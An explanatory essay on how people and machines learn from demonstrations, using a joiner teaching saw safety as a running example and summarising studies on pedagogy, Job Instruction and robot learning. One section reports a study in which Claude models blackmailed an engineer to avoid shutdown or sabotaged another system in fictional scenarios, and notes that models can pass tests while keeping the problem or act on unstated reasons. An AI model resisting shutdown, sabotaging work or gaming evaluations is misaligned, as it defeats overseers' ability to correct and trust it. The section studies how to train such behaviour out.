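P_teacher(d | h) ∝ P_learner(h | d)^α

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to". The more a demonstration would strengthen the learner's belief in the truth, the more often the teacher chooses it. If α is 0, the teacher picks at random from the demonstrations that fit the hypothesis, and if α is very large, he picks only the best. The learner then applies Bayes' rule, knowing that the teacher chose in this way:

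P_learner(h | d) ∝ P_teacher(d | h) P(h)

Each formula depends on the other. One way to solve them is to start with a teacher who chooses at random and apply the formulas in turn until the answers stop changing.

Suppose the shop requires the stick either for narrow boards only or for narrow and medium ones, and the newcomer thinks these rules equally likely. The joiner demonstrates one cut that requires the stick, using a narrow board. If he chose at random among the boards that require the stick, he would always pick a narrow one under the first rule and would do so half the time under the second. The probability of the first rule therefore rises from 1/2 to 2/3. But under the second rule, a helpful joiner would usually pick a medium board, because only that would rule out the first. With α = 1, he would pick a narrow board a quarter of the time, which raises the probability of the first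 rule to 4/5. Repeating this reasoning gives 6/7, then 8/9, and approaches certainty. In effect, the newcomer reasons that the joiner would have shown him a medium board if medium boards needed the stick.

That conclusion is dangerous if the joiner cut the board he happened to need that morning. The newcomer would push medium boards by hand because he overestimated how carefully the joiner had chosen the board. A learner gains from pedagogical sampling only if he is right that someone is teaching him.

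Shafto and colleagues tested whether people teach and learn in this way, using 73 undergraduates and a game about rectangles. The teachers saw a rectangle on a screen and marked points inside or outside it to help someone else work out where it was. Adjusted for area, 87% of their inside points were in the corners and 97% of their outside points were close to the edge, where they are most informative. Learners who believed a teacher had chosen two inside points tended to draw a rectangle with those points in its corners, while learners who had chosen the points themselves did not.

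In the game, everyone knew that the answer was a rectangle. But a joiner teaching a newcomer has to guess which rules the newcomer is considering, and he may not think of the wrong ones because he has known the right one for years.

### Showing and doing

People also move differently when they know that someone is learning from them. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of cooking a chicken. A cook washes his hands after touching the raw meat, but when teaching a beginner, he might make sure the beginner sees him wash them thoroughly, and the extra effort signals that the washing matters.

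Ho and colleagues extended pedagogical sampling to whole sequences of actions. In their model, a person only doing a task mostly takes efficient routes, while a person demonstrating it prefers routes from which an observer would infer the right reward function. They tested this with 59 people who moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach a named goal, while others earned a bonus if a partner did well after seeing their moves. For the two goals where the route could make a difference, demonstrators took the more revealing route in an average of 1.8 out of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for those only doing the task.

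In a second experiment, 58 people crossed a grid with tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost them points, depending on the round. People who were showing the task wandered over several safe colours and went back and forth between them. They revisited tiles 1.4 times on average, compared with 0.1 times for people who were only doing the task. Ho and colleagues then ran the routes through a standard inverse reinforcement learning program, which is designed on the assumption that everyone is only doing the task. Its estimates of the colours' values were still more accurate for the routes of people who were showing than for the routes of people who were only doing.

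The researchers probably helped the program by allowing it to give a positive value only to the goal tile, so it could not conclude that people crossed the orange tiles repeatedly because they enjoyed it. A learner without this restriction might conclude that, and a policy trained by behavioural cloning would learn to go back and forth too. Similarly, if the joiner holds up the push stick before a cut to draw attention to it, a newcomer may think he has to hold it up every time. Exaggeration makes an important step easier to notice, but the learner has to recognize it as exaggeration.

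### What children conclude from being taught

A learner who knows he is being taught can also draw conclusions from what the teacher leaves out. In *The Double-edged Sword of Pedagogy* (2011), Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues gave 85 children aged 4 to 6 a toy made of coloured pipes. One pipe squeaked when pulled. The toy also had a hidden light, a pad that played notes and a mirror inside a tube.

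An adult told one group of children that she would show them how the toy worked, and then made it squeak. With a second group she did the same but stopped right afterwards, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and with a fourth she only looked at the toy. She then encouraged all the children to figure out how the toy worked.

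| What the adult did | Playing time | Different actions tried | Other functions found, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught the squeak | 119 seconds | 4.0 | 0.72 |
| Taught it, then broke off | 180 seconds | 5.3 | 1.30 |
| Found it by accident | 133 seconds | 5.9 | 1.20 |
| Did not show it | 206 seconds | 6.2 | 1.15 |

Children in the first group seem to have assumed that a teacher who knew about other functions would have shown them. The interruption left children no reason to assume this, and the interrupted group found as many functions as children who had seen no demonstration. In a second experiment, children also explored less after overhearing an adult teach another child, but not after seeing her teach another adult. This makes sense if children think other children know about as little as they do, while adults may need to learn something different.

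Someone learning to use a saw should not experiment freely, so it helps if the lesson discourages experimenting. The main danger is that the learner will think the lesson was complete. If the joiner says "I'll show you how this saw works" and never mentions the riving knife, the learner has more reason to think the knife needs no attention than if he had only watched the joiner work. The interrupted lesson suggests that the joiner could reduce this danger by saying that he has left things out.

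Teaching may also make a learner hold on to a rule for longer. Butler, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences*, tested this with 48 three-year-olds, using much the same method as the 2011 experiment with the puppet Max. The adult again either addressed the child or was a stranger working at another table, but this time five puppets took turns doing the task differently.

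As in 2011, both groups objected about equally to the first puppet. With the second, children used the language of rules in an average of 0.42 of their two tasks if the adult had addressed them, compared with 0.13 if she had not. The groups did not differ in other kinds of protest, and by the third puppet they did not differ reliably in any kind. The result is fragile, since it depends on one puppet out of five and many children never objected. If it holds for adults, a newcomer whom the joiner has taught personally might keep using the push stick after seeing one colleague cut without it, but perhaps not after seeing several.

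Addressing a learner doesn't indicate which part of the action is the rule. For that, the demonstrator usually has to say something.

### Key points and reasons

During the Second World War, the US government's Training Within Industry programme taught supervisors in war industries a method called Job Instruction. It has four steps:

1. Prepare the worker. Find out what he already knows about the job, and place him where he can see it properly.
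2. Present the operation. Show and explain one step at a time, stressing the key points.
3. Try out his performance. Have him do the job and correct his errors, then have him explain the key points as he does it again.
4. Follow up. Let him work alone, tell him whom to ask for help, and check on him often at first and then less.

A key point is a detail that could make or break the job, injure the worker or make the work easier. Before the lesson, the instructor writes out the steps of the job and the key points of each. Later versions of the form add a column for reasons. For the joiner's cut, part of the form might look like this:

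| Step | Key point | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Check the saw | Riving knife within 8 mm of the blade | It stops the wood from closing up on the blade |
| Get ready | Gloves off | The blade can catch them |
| Feed the board | Push stick throughout, on a short board | A hand can slip |
| Clear up | Wait for the blade to stop | Brushing brings a hand near the teeth |

The newcomer could not have learned the first two key points by watching the cut. Writing the form before the demonstration also makes the joiner think about what he does automatically.

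When a joiner explains the reasons for each step, a newcomer can work out what to do in situations the joiner did not show, such as when the push stick is missing. The newcomer can also tell which steps are precautions and which are shop norms, and so whether a foreman's permission is enough to skip one.

Evidence suggests that the wartime programme worked, but does not show that key points or reasons were the cause. The agency in charge monitored about 600 companies, and by 1945 all of them had reported cutting training time by at least a quarter. But these companies were judging a programme they had chosen to join, while war production was changing much else about their work. *The Dynamics and Spillovers of Management Interventions* (Bianchi and Giorcelli, 2022) provides better evidence. It uses records on all 11,575 firms that applied to the programme and finds that the training improved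 firms' performance for years afterwards. However, the programme also taught supervisors to improve working methods and handle disputes, and a firm's performance is a poor measure of whether its workers learned the safety rules.

Explanations can also fail in ways that demonstrations do not. *Show or Tell?* compared the two in a cooperative teaching game in which the teacher and the learner sometimes saw different things. The mismatch hurt telling more than showing, but showing was less likely to convey nuance. A joiner who says "keep it tight against that edge" may be looking at an edge the newcomer can't see. If he presses the board against the fence as he says it, the newcomer can see which edge he means and learns from the words that the pressure matters. Job Instruction combines showing and telling in its second step.

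Explaining the reason for a step mainly takes the expert's time and attention. The expert must also know the reason, and the joiner may have forgotten why he stands to the left. A wrong reason can be worse than none, because a newcomer who believes that the stick only keeps his hands clean will see no need for it when the wood is clean.

### Telling a robot what to look at

Even a very simple explanation can help a robot. *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm that learns to put a cup under a coffee machine. If a bowl always stands beside the cup in the demonstrations, the robot can't tell whether to reach for the cup or for the place beside the bowl. With the paper's method, the person sticks small markers on the relevant objects and talks while demonstrating, saying, for example, "pick up the cup".

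In the method's first stage, software blacks out everything in the recorded images except the objects the person mentioned. The robot learns to act from these edited images and also learns to estimate the positions of the marked objects. In the second stage, another network learns to extract the same information from the full images, so the finished robot needs neither markers nor speech.

In a user study, ten people each spent five minutes teaching the robot with CIVIL's markers and speech, and five minutes teaching it by demonstration alone. They gave about 9 demonstrations with the additions and 11 without. The researchers used seven minutes of each kind of data to train one robot with CIVIL and another by ordinary behavioural cloning, then tested both with the coffee machine in several places. The robot trained with CIVIL succeeded in more than 77% of trials, and the other in about 40%.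 The additions were clearly worth having fewer demonstrations here, although eight of the ten people had used robots before and may have known better than most what to mark.

CIVIL also did well in a simulation where the robot had to pick up a red block. After 120 demonstrations with the block always on the left or right of the table, the robot almost always picked it up from the middle as well, while robots trained by other methods did so less than 20% of the time. This was partly because CIVIL also received extra images of randomly arranged scenes, labeled with the block's position. These images required no further demonstrations, but someone had to collect and label them.

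Dai and colleagues describe their method as teaching the robot why a person acts, but it does so only in a narrow sense. The markers and object names indicate what the person's actions depend on, not what the person is trying to achieve or prevent. A marker on the push stick would help a robot find the stick, but the robot still wouldn't know what to do if the stick were missing.

The method also treats anything the person doesn't mention as irrelevant, much as the children did with the toy. If the joiner talks about the board and the fence but not the guard, the software blacks out the guard. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may forget to mention an essential object, and suggest that the robot could remind them during the demonstration.

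An eye tracker can collect similar information without asking the demonstrator to do anything extra. *GABRIL* (2025) records where people look while they demonstrate, and penalizes the policy in training for concentrating on other parts of the image. It did better than ordinary cloning in Atari games and simulated driving. In the dashboard lamp example, drivers look at the pedestrian as they brake, so this penalty would discourage the policy from relying on the lamp. But people also glance at things that don't matter, and an eye tracker misses anything they use without looking at it, such as the pressure the joiner feels from the board and the sound of the motor slowing down.

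### Teaching a language model the reasons

Developers can give a language model much fuller explanations than this, because it learns from text. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how much such explanations help. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged another system's work, in fictional scenarios. The researchers wanted to train out this behaviour in a way that would carry over to other situations.

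They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar scenarios in which the assistant did nothing wrong. These are demonstrations in much the same sense as the joiner's cut. They then generated new transcripts in which the assistant was more likely to discuss its values and explain its decision. In a third, quite different set, a person facing an ethical dilemma asked for advice, and the assistant gave a thoughtful answer. The table lists the average rate of misbehaviour in three tests. The amounts are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

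| Additional training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, right action with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people with dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The result in the second row is probably weak because those transcripts are ambiguous. An assistant that continues its work without mentioning the chance to blackmail someone may have rejected the idea or may not have noticed it. The transcripts with reasons show that the assistant noticed the chance and why it refused.

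The advice also carried over better to other situations. The model trained on it did best overall on a broader automated assessment of behaviour. Training on near-copies of the test scenarios improved the test scores but not the results of separate audits. This is a particular danger for developers, because a model trained this way can pass the test and still have the problem the test was meant to detect.

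The quality of the explanations mattered a great deal. When preparing the advice, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, misbehaviour was 19%, so training on conversations about dilemmas achieved little on its own. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the researchers produced the better transcripts of similar scenarios by instructing the model to be honest, follow rules and leave final decisions to people. Those instructions may have changed more than the model's explanations.

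Kutasov and colleagues tested only some kinds of misbehaviour and say they don't fully understand why the methods work. They would not expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, a later document from the same company, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Both findings can be true, because reasons can generalize better than bare examples and still not generalize far enough.

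It is also hard to check whether a model has learned the reasons. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A model could therefore give the right reason and act on a different one. People can do this too. The apprentice carpenters described the correct use of a third ladder but climbed without it.

### Watching the learner try

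In the third step of Job Instruction, the newcomer does the task while the joiner watches. The joiner can then see what the newcomer took from the demonstration, including misunderstandings that neither of them knew about.

An attempt is much more useful if the situation differs from the one in the demonstration. If the newcomer cuts another short, narrow board, the joiner can't tell which rule the newcomer has learned. With a wide, short board, a newcomer who thinks only narrow boards need the stick will use his hand, and the joiner can stop him and correct the rule. Supervisors on building sites correct mistakes this way when they happen to see them, but a trainer can choose the board most likely to expose a mistake.

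The trainer has to be close enough to intervene. For dangerous jobs, such as sawing, the trainer can have the newcomer describe what he would do, or go through the motions with the saw switched off. Robots can make their mistakes in simulation, as long as the simulation includes the danger.

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, treats the demonstration and the work that follows as one game. The person and the robot are both scored by the person's reward function, which only the person knows. The robot therefore does better if it learns what the person wants, and the person does better by acting in ways that teach it.

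In one example, a person first makes two items, which can be paperclips, staples or one of each. A robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to the person and a staple 0.51. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would infer a preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, the two items are worth only 1.00, but the robot infers that the person values both kinds about equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

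The best demonstration is therefore not always the best way to do the job, which agrees with what Ho and colleagues observed in people. But such a demonstration works only if the robot interprets the person's choice as intended. The robot also considers only the possible preferences on the list it starts with. If the list covers only paperclips and staples, the robot will never discover that the person doesn't want it to use up all the steel.

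### Knowing when to ask

A learner who notices an ambiguity can ask about it. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren et al., 2023) presents a method for deciding when a robot should ask. Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A language model lists possible next steps and scores each one. The researchers have already set a threshold, using examples with known answers, so that the steps scoring above it include a correct one in a chosen share of cases, such as 85%. If only one step passes the threshold, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks for help. The chosen share is guaranteed only if new situations are like those in the examples.

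Asking interrupts someone, so a learner should do it only when the answer is worth more than the interruption. After five narrow cuts, the newcomer in the earlier calculation gave a probability of 0.4 to "always use the stick" and 0.6 to "only for narrow boards". Suppose he loses 1 point each time he uses the stick, but using it saves 10 points on average when a board needs it. He should then use the stick on a wide board, though there is a 60% chance that he is wasting a point. Knowing the rule would therefore save him an average of 0.6 points per wide board. If he loses 2 points by asking, a question is worthwhile for a stack of four wide boards but not for just one.

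A serious weakness of the calculation is that the learners who most need to ask often see no reason to. A newcomer who has never considered that the rule might depend on width is certain that he knows the rule, so he calculates that a question would tell him nothing new. A robot has the same problem if its language model gives one step a high score and the rest low ones, because the robot will go ahead without asking even if that step is wrong.

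The person who knows the job can partly make up for this by asking the questions himself. The joiner could ask what the newcomer would do with a wide board, with no push stick, or with a blade that jams halfway through the cut. Each question describes a distinguishing situation, and a wrong answer injures nobody. But he has to think of each situation first, and he may never mention wet boards if he hasn't cut one in years.
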